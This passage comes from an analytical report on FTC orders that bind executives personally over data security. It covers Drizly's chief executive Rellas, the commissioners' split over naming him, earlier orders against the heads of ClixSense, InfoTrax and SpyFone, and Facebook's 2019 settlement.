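Rellas's next known job resembled the third example. On 18 January 2023, nine days after the FTC issued the order, Global Drinks Intel reported that Cathy Lewenberg, Drizly's chief operating officer, had replaced Rellas as chief executive. The publication understood his new role to be Uber's global head of beverage alcohol. A Drizly spokesperson said the company was excited for what he would "bring to Uber" and did not connect the change with the order.

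Uber was a Relevant Business. The order excludes Drizly and any business that Drizly controls, but not the company that controls Drizly. Rellas's new title suggests a commercial job without responsibility for security, in which case Provision VII did not apply to him at Uber. Public accounts do not describe his duties, so this inference rests on the title alone. Uber had already settled with the FTC over data security in 2018, so the agency had another way to supervise the company.

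When Rellas changed jobs, the order required him to notify the FTC within 14 days. The order does not require the agency to publish these notices, so outsiders cannot tell whether he sent one or whether he described Uber as a Relevant Business.

In January 2024 Uber announced that it would close Drizly that March, according to *Uber's $1 billion bet on delivery app Drizly is getting shuttered* (Morris, 2024). It had bought Drizly for $1.1 billion less than three years earlier. Uber said it wanted to offer food, groceries and alcohol through a single app, Uber Eats, and did not say whether the breach had influenced the decision.

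The closure cut short most of the supervision the FTC had planned. If Drizly kept to the order's timetable, its first assessment was ready by about November 2023 and its first annual certification by January 2024. The next assessment would have covered two more years, but the business closed long before they ended. The order also binds Drizly's "successors and assigns", so the FTC could argue that Uber inherited the duties if it took over Drizly's operations or customer records. Rellas's own duties continue despite the closure, whether or not Uber inherited Drizly's.

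Public sources show no position for Rellas after Uber and no attempt by the FTC to enforce the order against him. In August 2026 the FTC's case page showed no further action and still gave the status as "Pending", which probably means only that the order remains in force. The lack of enforcement is weak evidence that Rellas has complied, because FTC investigations are normally confidential. He may also have held no position that triggers Provision VII, in which case he has not yet had any security duties under it to break.

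## The commissioners' disagreement over naming Rellas

All four FTC commissioners voted for the Drizly settlement. Christine Wilson, the only Republican, supported the case against the company but dissented from the decision to name its chief executive, Rellas. Lina Khan, who chaired the agency, and Alvaro Bedoya answered her in a joint statement, and Rebecca Slaughter, the third Democrat, wrote her own. The three Democrats had a majority without Wilson, so her objection could not have changed the outcome.

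Slaughter had wanted the FTC to look harder at executives for some years. Chakravarty and Zambrano (2023), in *Federal Trade Commission Finalizes Order Holding Drizly, LLC and Its CEO Accountable*, note that when the FTC settled a children's privacy case in 2019 with Musical.ly, the video app that became TikTok, she and another commissioner said investigators should make it a priority to uncover the role of officers and directors. She raised the subject again in an October 2020 speech, which Alvarez, Jehl and colleagues (2022), in *Willkie Farr Discusses Personal Liability for Executives*, cite as a forerunner of the Drizly order. She later said the agency had included Rellas to help ensure that corporate leaders meet their obligations, according to MLex's *US FTC Commissioner Slaughter says Drizly CEO included in data breach settlement*.

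### Wilson's case

The account of Wilson's argument that follows relies on news outlets and law firms that quoted her statement, not on the statement itself.

She wrote that in most large companies she would expect chief executives to have "little to no involvement with, and no direct knowledge of" the practices the FTC investigates, CyberScoop reported. *Security Breach Results in FTC Action, With Accompanying Executive Liability* (Bryan, Friel and Dull, 2022) quotes her remark that chief executives have hundreds of issues to navigate. She thought companies were better placed than federal regulators to judge "what risks require the regular attention of a CEO".

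According to Polsinelli, Wilson wrote in her statement that the FTC had traditionally weighed several factors before naming a chief executive, including whether effective relief required it and how much the person knew about the conduct and took part in it. She did not think these factors favored naming Rellas. The complaint did not allege that he ran security day to day or was responsible for decisions about security policies or programs.

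She also worried that a standard this broad could let the FTC hold liable the chief executives of most companies it pursues, according to The Record's *FTC seeks action against Drizly — and its CEO — for cybersecurity failures*. She thought other companies would take the naming of Rellas as a sign that the FTC meant to "substitute its own judgment about corporate priorities and governance decisions" for theirs, not as a warning about lax security.

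In the passages these sources quote, Wilson says that the FTC should have refrained from naming Rellas, not that the law prevented it from doing so. The law firm Wilson Sonsini summarized her position more strongly, saying she thought the FTC had no authority to prescribe companies' priorities. That may be a fair summary of her full statement, but the quoted passages are about who is better placed to set those priorities.

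### The reply from Khan and Bedoya

Khan and Bedoya answered that running a big company does not entitle anyone to put other goals ahead of legal duties. They wanted the FTC to make sure boards weigh their companies' legal obligations, and said protecting data must be a priority for any chief executive.

Their second reason was that executives "sometimes bounce from company to company, notwithstanding blemishes on their track record". They cited an article about Adam Neumann, the founder of the office-sharing company WeWork, who had found investors for a new venture. His troubles at WeWork did not involve data security. Finally, they argued that holding individuals accountable gives companies and their officers a better incentive to obey the law.

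Khan and Bedoya also restated Wilson's position unfairly. According to them, she believed that chief executives of large companies must be free to decide whether to pay attention to data security at all. The passages that others quoted make a narrower point about which risks deserve a chief executive's regular attention. Wilson had also just voted to charge Drizly for neglecting security.

### Whether Drizly was a large company

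Wilson's point about large companies doesn't fit Drizly well. Drizly had more than 360 employees, according to the FTC's complaint, and probably fewer when Rellas took over in 2018, because its business grew quickly during 2020. But it was large in other respects. It worked with more than 4,000 retailers and held nearly 7,000 customer records per employee.

Headcount matters because Wilson relied on the distance between a chief executive and the people who do the work. That distance could easily explain why Rellas did not know about one colleague's forgotten GitHub access. It much less plausibly explains how he could have overlooked that nobody on his senior team was in charge of security, since the FTC alleged that he had hired senior executives for seven other areas himself.

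Khan and Bedoya could have made this point but did not. They accepted the premise of a "big company" and added that data protection becomes more important as a company grows. This left Wilson's fear about later cases unanswered, because a duty that grows with company size would fall hardest on the executives furthest from the details. They could have argued more narrowly that a chief executive who personally fills the senior posts, and whose company has already had one incident, is responsible for not including security among those posts.

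### Whether delegating security answers the charge

The complaint would have allowed Rellas to "properly delegate" security to someone else. This partly answers Wilson's concern, because a chief executive with hundreds of other issues could satisfy the FTC by appointing one good person and supporting them.

Law firms disagreed about how far this protection goes. Wilson Sonsini suggested that companies appoint a senior official responsible for security to reduce the risk to their chief executives. Mintz's *Ding Dong* (2022) was stricter, concluding that company leaders must be involved in oversight themselves and can no longer leave it only to designated security or IT staff. The complaint better supports Wilson Sonsini's reading, because it criticizes Rellas for not appointing such an official and nowhere for failing to supervise one he had appointed.

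But the FTC's sentence depends on the word "properly", which the complaint does not define. A head of security who has no budget, or who reports to a manager three levels below the chief executive, might not count. Under the authority-to-control test, a chief executive who delegates security still has authority over it, so the FTC could name that person even after a good appointment, though it would be less likely to want to. Wilson was therefore right that the legal standard is broad, even if the FTC's theory against Rellas was more modest.

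Delegation may also shift the risk to someone else. Reed Smith (2023) pointed out that future cases could involve executives whose jobs relate more directly to data security.

### Legal duties and business judgment

Wilson voted for the complaint, so she accepted that there was reason to believe Drizly's security was unlawful. That weakens her argument about corporate priorities, because a company is not free to choose an unlawful level of security. Her remaining objection is to the FTC deciding which officer should have dealt with the problem and how the company should have organized its management.

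That objection has some force. No FTC rule required an alcohol delivery company to hire a head of security. Farella Braun + Martel recommended the FTC's Safeguards Rule as a guide to what the agency expects, but noted that the rule covers only financial institutions. D'Ambra, Medeiros and Stein (2022), in *FTC Action against Data-Breach Victim and its CEO Could Signal New Era*, thought the lack of a head of security was one of the main reasons the FTC had named Rellas. If they were right, the FTC named him in large part because of a staffing decision that no rule governed.

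Khan and Bedoya's claim that protecting data "is not discretionary" is too simple as well. The unfairness test itself requires some weighing of costs, which was easy in Drizly's case because the missing measures were cheap. If a safeguard cost a company a tenth of its revenue and experts disagreed about whether it worked, a chief executive could decide against it in good faith and still face a complaint. Wilson's warning about regulators replacing business judgment would be much more persuasive in that case.

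The order interferes with business judgment less than Wilson suggested, because it leaves the choice of safeguards to the company that Rellas runs. Mintz was unsure whether the FTC meant the yearly report to the board to check the chief executive, to involve boards in security, or both. Either purpose fits Khan and Bedoya's wish for boards to consider legal obligations, and neither requires a board to spend a particular amount.

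### Whether the FTC needed to bind Rellas

One of Wilson's factors was whether effective relief requires naming an individual. The answer depends on which consumers the relief is meant to protect. Drizly's customers gained very little from the obligations placed on Rellas, because the company's own obligations were stricter and lasted longer. His obligations protect the customers of businesses he might lead later, which an order against Drizly alone could not have done.

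Khan and Bedoya's argument about executives who move on addresses this factor, and Rellas partly bore it out by leaving Drizly within days of the final order. But he apparently went to Uber, which the FTC was already supervising. The personal order would add most if he founded or took over a company the FTC had never dealt with.

Their answer on Wilson's other factor, knowledge and participation, was weaker, and Wilson had the stronger argument. They relied on the claim that someone had "alerted" Rellas in 2018, but the complaint did not go that far.

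### What the settlement left undecided

Rellas settled without admitting the FTC's allegations, so he was not found liable, though some lawyers wrote that he was. Alvarez and colleagues called the settlement the first time a senior officer "has been found to have personal civil liability" for a company's security breach, and D'Ambra and colleagues referred to the decision "to find Mr. Rellas personally liable". Rellas was also not the first individual to come under an FTC order over data security, since an earlier order bound the owner of a smaller website, ClixSense.

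The consent order therefore does not show whether Wilson or the majority was right about Rellas. A judge in a contested case would look to decisions such as *Ross* and *POM Wonderful*, and would owe no deference to a settlement that no court reviewed. The dissent has no legal force either. D'Ambra and colleagues thought it was unclear how much the dissent would influence the FTC's later choices. But those choices are discretionary, so a commission with a different majority could adopt Wilson's factors without any change in the law, and executives would then face less risk.

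### Does personal liability deter?

Khan and Bedoya's point about incentives is a prediction about how executives will behave. The only support they cited was the FTC's earlier action against SpyFone and its chief executive. That action shows that the agency had named an executive before, but not that other executives changed their behavior.

The case got lawyers' attention. D'Ambra and colleagues expected companies to put more resources into reducing cyber risks and to hire senior staff to oversee data security. Whitney Merrill, a privacy lawyer who used to work at the FTC, told CyberScoop that the agency probably hoped to change how people think about privacy and security. The lawyers' attention counts a little against Wilson's claim that naming Rellas would not put the market on notice about security, but it is weak evidence of deterrence. Law firms have a commercial reason to tell clients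 that a risk is growing, and nobody appears to have measured whether companies followed their advice.

Research on other kinds of personal liability gives a better idea of what to expect. Naaraayanan and Nielsen (2020), in *Does Personal Liability Deter Individuals from Serving on Corporate Boards?*, studied a reform in India that made independent directors, who sit on a board without managing the company, personally liable for fraud. Directors who stayed attended more meetings. But more directors left, and the deterrent was stronger at companies with high legal and regulatory risk. The reform drove out both directors with poor attendance records and directors with valuable expertise. Naaraayanan and Nielsen estimated from share price reactions to director replacements that the reform lowered the value of firms by 1.16 percent.

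The Indian reform was far harsher than the Drizly order. It imposed unlimited liability, and courts froze directors' personal assets. Rellas paid nothing, and would face a financial penalty only if he broke the order. But Reed Smith thought that obligations of this kind could significantly limit an executive's employability, which may be the real deterrent. If so, the Indian results suggest that capable executives may avoid companies with weak security, which need them most. Neither side in the FTC discussed this risk.

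Evidence from Britain makes that worry seem less serious. In 2016 the UK introduced rules to make senior managers in financial firms more accountable. Hickman and Brener (2024), in *Accountability in UK Financial Services*, interviewed senior people in the industry about the results. Several said managers made decisions more conscientiously and kept clearer records of how they had reached them. Others complained of a "cover your back" mentality, in which managers call their lawyers and avoid risk. Interviewees generally thought the rules had little effect on recruitment or retention, although they had put off some candidates, particularly for non-executive posts.

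Interviews with insiders are limited evidence of whether conduct improved, since managers may overrate their own professionalism. The complaint about defensive behavior also matters for security. An executive who fears personal liability can respond by fixing weaknesses or by producing documents that show diligence, and much of what Provision VII requires is documentation. Its testing requirements partly guard against this, because a penetration test can expose a program that is documented but mostly not carried out.

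The British rules also address Khan and Bedoya's concern about executives who change companies. Firms must obtain references from previous employers before they appoint senior staff, so that what the industry calls "rolling bad apples" cannot simply move on. The requirement covers everyone in a senior post, whereas the FTC has to bring a case against each person. However, employers afraid of being sued write vague references, which makes the requirement less effective.

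How often regulators act is a further difficulty. The published version of the British study, *The Senior Managers and Certification Regime in UK practice and global context* (2025), found that a lack of enforcement seemed to matter little except as a signal. But British managers work under standing rules and regular supervision, while most American chief executives hear from the FTC about security only if something goes wrong. In *Deterring Corporate Crime*, Arlen and Kornhauser (2022) argue that governments must detect misconduct reliably to deter it, whether through formal punishment or social disapproval. They also consider company liability vital, and Wilson supported that part of the Drizly case.

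Drizly's failings came to light because criminals put its customer records up for sale. A company with equally poor security and better luck might never have been investigated. Alvarez and colleagues considered it an open question how often regulators would name executives even after a breach. A chief executive deciding whether to hire a head of security would have to weigh the certain expense of a salary against a possible breach and the smaller chance that the FTC would name an executive over it.

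## Owners of small companies bound by the FTC: ClixSense, InfoTrax and SpyFone

Before it named Rellas, the FTC had issued personal orders over data security against the heads of three smaller companies: James Grago of ClixSense, Mark Rawlins of InfoTrax and Scott Zuckerman of SpyFone. Zuckerman's case is the most useful for judging how such orders work, because FTC staff found that he was violating his order and he later asked the agency to cancel it.

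### ClixSense

ClixSense was a website that paid people to watch advertisements and complete surveys. Grago ran it in his own name without forming a company, and its revenue reached $9.1 million in 2016, according to Carey's *Twenty Years Under the Microscope*.

The breach began in February 2016, when Grago himself downloaded a browser extension onto a computer connected to the ClixSense network. A user had warned him in late 2015 about the extension, which let people collect money for advertisements they had not watched. Over the next several months, hackers used the extension to gather information for attacks. In September a hacker got into an old server that still had its default login details and used it to reach the active one.

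The FTC alleged that the hackers downloaded a file on 6.6 million people, about 500,000 of them in the United States, and offered the details of about 2.7 million for sale. The stolen data included passwords and Social Security numbers. ClixSense had stored them unencrypted while telling users that it used "the latest security and encryption techniques".

The order became final in July 2019. It requires Grago to have an information security program at any business he controls that collects or keeps personal information. If the business collects that information online, an independent professional must assess the program every two years for 20 years. Grago must also certify his compliance to the FTC every year. Bloomberg Law's *Operator of Hacked Website Faces FTC Data Security Requirements* (2019) linked these terms to the agency's new approach to security orders that year. Carey thought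 the terms were elaborate for a fairly small business that wasn't in an especially sensitive industry.

ClixSense is a weak precedent for naming a corporation's chief executive because there was no company to charge. The FTC had to proceed against Grago or drop the case.

On the day it announced the ClixSense settlement, the FTC also announced one with i-Dressup, a dress-up games website, and two of its officers. A hacker had accessed information about 2.1 million i-Dressup users, including about 245,000 who had said they were under 13. The site and its owners agreed to pay $35,000 in civil penalties and to stop collecting personal information until they had a security program. The FTC could seek a penalty for a first violation because it sued under the children's online privacy law, not Section 5.

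### InfoTrax and the campground

InfoTrax, a Utah technology company, ran back-office systems for multi-level marketing firms, which sell through networks of distributors. Its services included orders, accounting and data security, according to Mondaq (2019). The FTC alleged that a hacker broke into its server and its clients' websites more than 20 times between May 2014 and March 2016 and accessed the personal information of more than a million people. According to Hunton, a law firm, the alleged failures included keeping sensitive data in readable text, not systematically deleting data the company no longer needed, and lacking adequate tools for detecting intruders, which would help explain why the break-ins went on for almost two years.

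The InfoTrax case is closer to Drizly's because the FTC charged a company and also named its head. Rawlins, the founder, was no longer InfoTrax's chief executive by the time of the settlement. The FTC issued the final order on 30 December 2019 and announced it on 6 January 2020.

The FTC order covers InfoTrax and any business that InfoTrax or Rawlins controls, except businesses that own, lease or operate the Aravada Springs Campground in Bunkerville, Nevada, "solely to the extent" that they run the campground. If one of them also started selling camping equipment online, that part of its business would need a security program.

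The order gives no reason for the exception. Presumably Rawlins had a stake in the campground and his lawyers asked for the exception. In any case, it shows that a respondent can negotiate the scope of a personal order before signing it.

The order also requires less of Rawlins's other businesses than of InfoTrax. It lists seven specific safeguards for InfoTrax, such as tools for detecting altered files, whereas the other businesses must choose safeguards that suit their own risks. The FTC later divided the duties of Drizly and Rellas in much the same way.

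### What the Drizly order added

The orders against Grago, Rawlins and Zuckerman all impose security duties only for businesses they control. If Rawlins became chief executive of a company that other people owned, those duties would apply only if he controlled it, and his order does not define control. He would still have to tell the FTC about the job within 14 days, because his reporting duties cover any business for which he performs services, "whether as an employee or otherwise". Grago's order has the same reporting rule. The FTC was therefore already requiring people to report new jobs, but mainly so that it knew where they were.

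Provision VII was the new element in the Drizly order. It attaches security duties to certain jobs Rellas might hold, even at a company he does not control. In most other respects, the FTC's demands on Rellas were milder than those it had made of the three men before him.

| | Grago (ClixSense) | Rawlins (InfoTrax) | Zuckerman (SpyFone) | Rellas (Drizly) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final order | July 2019 | December 2019 | December 2021 | January 2023 |
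| Other businesses covered | Any he controls | Any he controls, except the campground | Any he controls | Any he owns a majority of, runs, or serves as a senior officer responsible for security |
| Minimum number of consumers | None | None | None | 25,000 |
| Outside assessment of those businesses | Every two years for 20 years | Every two years for 20 years | Every two years for 20 years | None |
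| Yearly certification for those businesses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The wider reach and the lighter duties are probably connected. An owner can tell his own company to hire an assessor, but a chief executive who works for a board may not be able to, and the company would be paying for a lapse that happened at another company. Wilson's worry that a board could make compliance impossible also hardly arises when an order covers only companies the person controls.

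### Wilson's earlier votes

Christine Wilson, who dissented over Rellas, had voted for all three earlier orders. The commissioners approved both the final order against Grago and the InfoTrax order 5-0. They accepted the SpyFone settlement 5-0 in September 2021 and later made it final 4-0. The final order lists Wilson among the four.

Two of these votes fit the factors she later relied on, which included an executive's knowledge and participation. Grago ran his site himself and installed the extension that let the hackers in. According to the FTC's *Decision*, Zuckerman created SpyFone's websites, hired the companies that serviced them and signed its contracts.

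Wilson's vote on Rawlins is harder to reconcile with her dissent. The order finds that he "formulated, directed, or controlled" InfoTrax's policies or practices, which is almost the same wording the FTC used for Rellas. Neither the order nor the FTC's announcement describes any security decision he made. Wilson may have known more about his role or expected more of someone whose company sold data security as a service. Whatever her reasons, her vote shows that she had no objection in principle to naming the head of a corporation after a breach.

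### SpyFone's breach and the 2021 order

Support King, a company in Puerto Rico, sold phone-monitoring apps under the name SpyFone. A buyer who installed an app on another person's phone could read that person's messages, look at their photos and track their movements. One version also let the buyer turn on the microphone and take pictures remotely. The phone's settings listed the apps as "System Service", so the phone's owner was unlikely to notice them. Critics call such products stalkerware because stalkers and abusive partners use them.

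In August 2018 a hacker got into SpyFone's server and obtained photos, audio recordings, locations and other data on about 2,200 people. The FTC (2021) alleged that the company had not encrypted the photos and text messages it stored, and had sent purchasers' passwords in plain text. After the breach Zuckerman told purchasers that the company was working with data security firms and would coordinate with law enforcement. According to the complaint, he did neither. The case against him was therefore much stronger than the one against Rellas, whom the FTC never accused of personally misleading anyone about a breach.

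Zuckerman settled, and the FTC issued the final order on 20 December 2021. The order permanently bans him from selling monitoring products. It also requires a security program at any business he controls that collects personal information, with outside assessments every two years if the business collects it online. It has no equivalent of Rawlins's campground exception.

### How an assessment exposed the violation

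The first assessment had to cover the 180 days after the order, a period that ended in June 2022. Zuckerman had until mid-August to have it finished, and then ten days to send it to the FTC.

On 6 March 2023 FTC staff wrote to Scott Zuckerman, SpyFone's chief executive, that he was violating the order. SpyFone had closed, but his new businesses were still collecting personal information. The FTC later explained that the assessor of these businesses had relied only on attestations about the security program, although the order forbids any finding based solely on the word of a business's own management. The assessment still found several deficiencies in the program.

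Over the following year Zuckerman improved the program under FTC oversight and hired a different assessor. By February 2024, 26 months after the order, the new assessor considered the program adequate, with two areas still to improve, and Zuckerman gave the FTC a timetable for improving them.

The assessment was badly done but still useful to the FTC. It reported gaps in the program and showed that nobody independent had properly checked it. Without the assessment, the FTC would have relied on Zuckerman's own reports and certifications, or on whatever its staff thought to request.

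Rellas's future companies are not subject to this check. If one of them had security as poor as that of Zuckerman's ventures, the FTC would most likely learn of it only after another breach.

But assessments have weaknesses too. The SpyFone order let an FTC official approve or reject the assessor, yet the first assessor still did poor work. If the report arrived on time, FTC staff took about six months to object to it. The order also requires Zuckerman to submit only the initial assessment. He has to keep the later ones and provide them on request, so the FTC could miss a poor one by not asking for it.

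Grago's FTC order requires a qualified assessor but does not forbid the assessor from relying on management's word, so the agency would have had less to object to if that had happened at ClixSense. The Drizly order's rule against relying "primarily" on managers is stricter than the SpyFone order's.

### The petition and its costs

In his June 2025 *Petition to Reopen and Vacate or Modify FTC Consent Order*, Zuckerman asked the FTC to cancel the order. Failing that, he asked it to free all his businesses, including a restaurant in Puerto Rico and some planned tourism ventures, from reporting, audits and other compliance duties. He was willing to keep the ban on selling monitoring software.

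His main complaint was the cost. He put his legal fees in the original case at more than $300,000 and the yearly cost of compliance at more than $100,000, made up as follows:

- $50,000 to $75,000 for lawyers
- $20,000 to $40,000 for third-party audits
- $20,000 to $30,000 in lost working time on reports

These items add up to between $90,000 and $145,000, so the total is plausible on his own figures, though he attached no accounts to support them. Legal fees make up more than half, and the audits, which exposed the violation, are a much smaller part. For a business with 25,000 customers, the level at which the Drizly order starts to apply, audits at that price would cost between $0.80 and $1.60 per customer a year. That is not trivial for a small shop, and it gives some idea of the audit costs the FTC spared Rellas's future companies.

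Zuckerman also argued that circumstances had changed. Support King had closed, and he said the FTC under its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had turned toward cases with clear evidence of consumer harm. He said the company had only marketed an Indian firm's software, had fewer than 1,000 American customers, and had been the victim of vigilante hackers and hostile press coverage.

His legal arguments were weak. He cited four court decisions, including *LabMD*, but three of them were older than the order he had signed, so they could not count as changes in the law since then. The fourth, the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling in *Axon Enterprise v. FTC*, concerned where companies can bring constitutional challenges to the agency, not what its orders may require. *LabMD* does support his claim that orders must be specific, but his real objection was to how many businesses the order covered, and its text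 was clear on that point.

Reed Smith's *Not So Settled After All* noted that the petition left out the allegations of secret surveillance, and that Zuckerman had agreed to the order with a lawyer's help. The firm called the procedure little known and wondered whether many similar petitions would follow.

### The public comments

The FTC (2025) took comments until 19 August and received 27. About 21 opposed the petition and six supported it. Two of the six came from close friends of Zuckerman's and one from Zuckerman himself. The FTC disregarded his comment because its rules require a petitioner to put all his evidence in the petition.

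The fullest opposition came from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and five other advocacy groups. EPIC (2025) argued that companies watch FTC orders to learn what the agency will tolerate, and that a consent order has less effect if one side can escape it later. It added that existing orders have become one of the agency's better ways to obtain a financial remedy since *AMG Capital Management*, in which the Supreme Court limited the FTC's power to seek redress. If the FTC lifted the order and Zuckerman broke the law again, the agency could have more trouble responding.

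People who oppose stalkerware had the most reason to comment, so the commenters were not a representative sample of the public. Their argument about deterrence is still a prediction, as it was when Khan and Bedoya made it about Drizly. EPIC's *FTC Denies Stalkerware CEO’s Attempt to Evade Consent Decree* (2025) reports that the FTC nevertheless gave the argument weight and quoted EPIC and a network of domestic violence groups in its decision.

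### The standard for reopening an order

Section 5 of the FTC Act lets the agency reopen an order if changed conditions of fact or law require it, or if the public interest does. The respondent has to prove one of these grounds with specific facts in a sworn statement.

The FTC interprets "changed conditions" narrowly. The change must remove the need for the order or make it unfair to keep applying it. A change in the law counts only if the order conflicts with the new law. A change in the facts does not count if the parties could reasonably have foreseen it when they negotiated the settlement.

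The public interest ground leaves more room for argument. A respondent can try to show that a modified order would achieve the same purpose more efficiently, or that the existing order's costs appear to outweigh its benefits to consumers. If the respondent succeeds on either ground, the FTC reopens the matter and weighs the reasons for and against a change. The respondent still has the burden of proof at that stage.

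EPIC proposed a stricter test, drawn from a 1932 Supreme Court case, under which a respondent must show a "grievous wrong" caused by unforeseen conditions. The FTC did not adopt that test and did not need to, since the petition failed under the ordinary standard.

### Why the FTC refused

The FTC denied the petition 2-0 in an order dated 5 December 2025. Ferguson and Mark Meador, both Republicans, were the only commissioners who took part. Zuckerman had named Ferguson and appealed to his views on regulation.

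The commissioners found no relevant change of fact. SpyFone's closure was foreseeable and intended, because the order banned its business. It was also foreseeable that the order would apply to Zuckerman's other companies, because its terms expressly covered them. On the law, the commissioners cited an August 2025 letter from Ferguson to technology companies as a sign that the FTC still expected reasonable security.

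On the public interest, the commissioners argued that the order cost Zuckerman's businesses very little if they collected no personal information, and that its safeguards were justified if they collected any. The outside assessments had found that they collected significant amounts. The argument overlooks businesses that hold a little data and pay a lot to comply, but Zuckerman gave the FTC no figures to show that his were among them. He did not disclose his revenue, so the commissioners could not tell whether $100,000 a year was a heavy burden.

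They were less fair about his sworn statement. They quoted him as swearing that his ventures had no connection to data collection, but left out part of the sentence. He had denied any connection to "monitoring software, data collection, or any similar industry", which could mean merely that he was not in the business of selling data. Even on that reading, the statement was misleading because it did not indicate how much customer information his companies held.

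The commissioners also wrote that he could control the costs. They said he had failed to comply in three of the previous four years, which had probably added to his legal bills, and that some compliance issues were still unresolved. They did not list the three years or describe the unresolved issues. They may have meant 2022, 2023 and the beginning of 2024, the period covered by the March 2023 letter and the repairs that followed.

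The denial shows that a change of party did not end existing personal security orders. It is much weaker evidence that the same commissioners would name another chief executive in a new order, because Zuckerman was easy to refuse. He had sold spying tools, allegedly lied about a breach and then violated his order.

Rellas would have a better case if he ever petitioned, though probably not a winning one. Drizly's closure would not help him, because Provision VII has always concerned his other companies. He would do better to argue from the public interest, supported by a clean record and proper accounts. Even then, he would have to explain why he could not have foreseen the cost when he signed.

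### No penalty, then a new lawsuit

Zuckerman appears to have paid no penalty for violating the order. In May 2026 the FTC's case page listed the 2021 order and the refusal to change it, but no enforcement action. The lack of a listing is fairly good evidence, because the FTC would have had to go to federal court to get a penalty, and the case would normally have left a public record.

When the FTC announced the settlement, the maximum penalty was $43,280 per violation. If a court had counted a single continuing failure as a new violation each day, the total between the March 2023 letter and February 2024 would have passed $14 million. A court probably would not have imposed that on a small business that was fixing its program. But a respondent who looks at the case will notice that Zuckerman paid for lawyers, a new assessor and the repairs, and apparently nothing else.

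On 22 October 2026 the FTC (2026) announced a new suit over what it called a government impersonation scheme. Diaz (2026), in *Lawsuit Filed Against Two Companies for Alleged Passport Service Scams*, named Zuckerman and two companies he owns, GovAssist and Entry, as the defendants. The FTC alleges that they used search advertisements to pose as official passport services and have collected over $40 million from more than 300,000 people since at least October 2023. No court has ruled on the allegations. Diaz mentioned the 2021 order only as the result of an unrelated case and did not report any claim that Zuckerman had broken it.

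If the allegations are true, Zuckerman deceived consumers despite the order, but the order was designed to prevent deception only in surveillance and data security. It may have mattered more for the applicants' data. Whittaker (2026), in *Phony visa application and passport sites face U.S. government crackdown*, noted that such websites take people's personal information as well as their money. EPIC had understood from an earlier FTC letter that GovAssist was outside the order's scope, but this is hard to reconcile with the order's text, which covers any business Zuckerman controls. The FTC has not named the businesses the assessors examined, so it is unclear whether GovAssist was among them.

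In the suit, the FTC also alleges a revenue figure, which the petition lacked: $40 million over three years, or about $13 million a year. This is revenue, not profit, and some of it came in after Zuckerman filed the petition. But if the FTC is right, the yearly compliance cost he called an excessive burden was less than 1 percent of the two companies' revenue.

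## Executives of larger companies: Facebook, Amazon and Cerebral

Grago, Rawlins and Zuckerman headed small companies, where few managers stood between the head of the business and its security. At a large company, many managers share each decision, and the company can afford years of litigation. The FTC has tested its power over executives of such companies only a few times. It settled with Facebook in 2019 without naming the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. In 2023 it sued three Amazon executives over how the company sold Prime subscriptions. In 2024 the government sued Kyle Robertson, former chief executive of the online mental health company Cerebral, partly over the handling of patient data. Cerebral was a start-up, but Robertson is the only one of these executives to contest personal charges over privacy.

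### Facebook's settlement

A 2012 FTC order barred Facebook from misleading users about privacy and required it to have a reasonable privacy program. In March 2018, news reports revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had used a personality quiz to harvest data on millions of Facebook users. After a year-long investigation, the FTC (2019) alleged that Facebook had broken the order by letting apps collect data about their users' friends, even friends who had chosen stricter privacy settings.

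Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9 percent of its 2018 revenue, and neither admitted nor denied the allegations. It also had to set up a privacy committee of independent directors and appoint compliance officers whom only that committee could remove. The commissioners approved the settlement 3-2. Joe Simons, the Republican chairman, Noah Phillips and Christine Wilson voted for it. The Democrats Rohit Chopra and Rebecca Slaughter voted against it, partly because of how it treated Zuckerberg.

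Facebook is the settlement's only respondent. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019) names Zuckerberg in its definition of "Principal Executive Officer". The term refers to Zuckerberg, "acting solely in his official capacity", for as long as he is chief executive or president, and then to whoever succeeds him.

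Every quarter, that officer and the compliance officers sign a certification that Facebook's privacy program meets the order's requirements in all material respects, and that Facebook knows of no material breach of those requirements that it has not corrected or disclosed. Once a year they certify the same about the whole order. The first certifications came due after the order had been in force for a year.

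Zuckerberg may base his signature only on his own knowledge, on statements from the staff who run the program, and on certain internal documents, mainly summaries of privacy reviews and reports of serious incidents. The order entitles him to rely on these sources, so he does not have to investigate anything himself.

### How certifying differs from a personal order

Facebook has the duty to certify. If Zuckerberg refused to sign, the company would be in breach. If he left, his successor would sign, and the order would not bind him at his next company. Drizly's order requires a similar annual certification, which passed to another manager when Rellas stepped down. Provision VII still applied to Rellas because it binds him personally.

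Zuckerberg also has to be truthful about what he knows, whereas Rellas has to "ensure" a result. If staff at each man's company skipped a required step and hid it from everyone above them, Zuckerberg's certification would be mistaken but honest, while Rellas would have failed in his duty.

Zuckerberg's position is riskier than Rellas's in one respect, because according to the FTC, a false certification exposes the person who signs it to civil and criminal penalties. The criminal risk presumably comes from the general federal law against lying to the government, under which prosecutors would have to prove that Zuckerberg knew the statement was false. Rellas faces only civil penalties for a security lapse, unless he lies in a sworn report.

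The Facebook order bound Zuckerberg even though it did not name him. Chopra (2019), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*, pointed out that FTC orders bind a company's officers and directors whether or not the agency names them. Courts have required such officers to take "all reasonable steps" to see that the company complies. He cited two consent decrees from the 1990s under which officers paid penalties for violating orders that had not named them.

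Naming an executive who stays at the same company adds less than the publicity around Drizly suggested. Even if the FTC had not named Rellas, he would have had to take reasonable steps to make Drizly comply. Naming him added a duty that he carried to other companies, and reasonable effort would not excuse a failure to meet it.

### Why the FTC did not sue Zuckerberg

The majority wrote that suing Zuckerberg over past violations would not serve the public interest, according to ProgramBusiness' *Facebook Agrees to Pay $5 Billion in FTC Settlement*. They preferred relief that "solves concrete problems, rather than venting frustration with individuals". Simons told reporters that the only alternative was years of litigation that would probably win "far less", according to Next TV's *FTC's Simons*.

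When asked why the agency had not questioned Zuckerberg under oath, James Kohm, the FTC's enforcement chief for consumer protection, indicated that Facebook had accepted a larger payment and more protections for the public than it would have if Zuckerberg had had to testify, since testimony would have exposed him to further lawsuits. PubKGroup took Kohm's remark from an article by David Dayen, who argued that Facebook had in effect bribed the agency. That is too strong, because the money went to the US Treasury and the agency got conditions it wanted. But if Kohm was right, Facebook paid extra to keep its chief executive from testifying, and a smaller company could not have made that offer.

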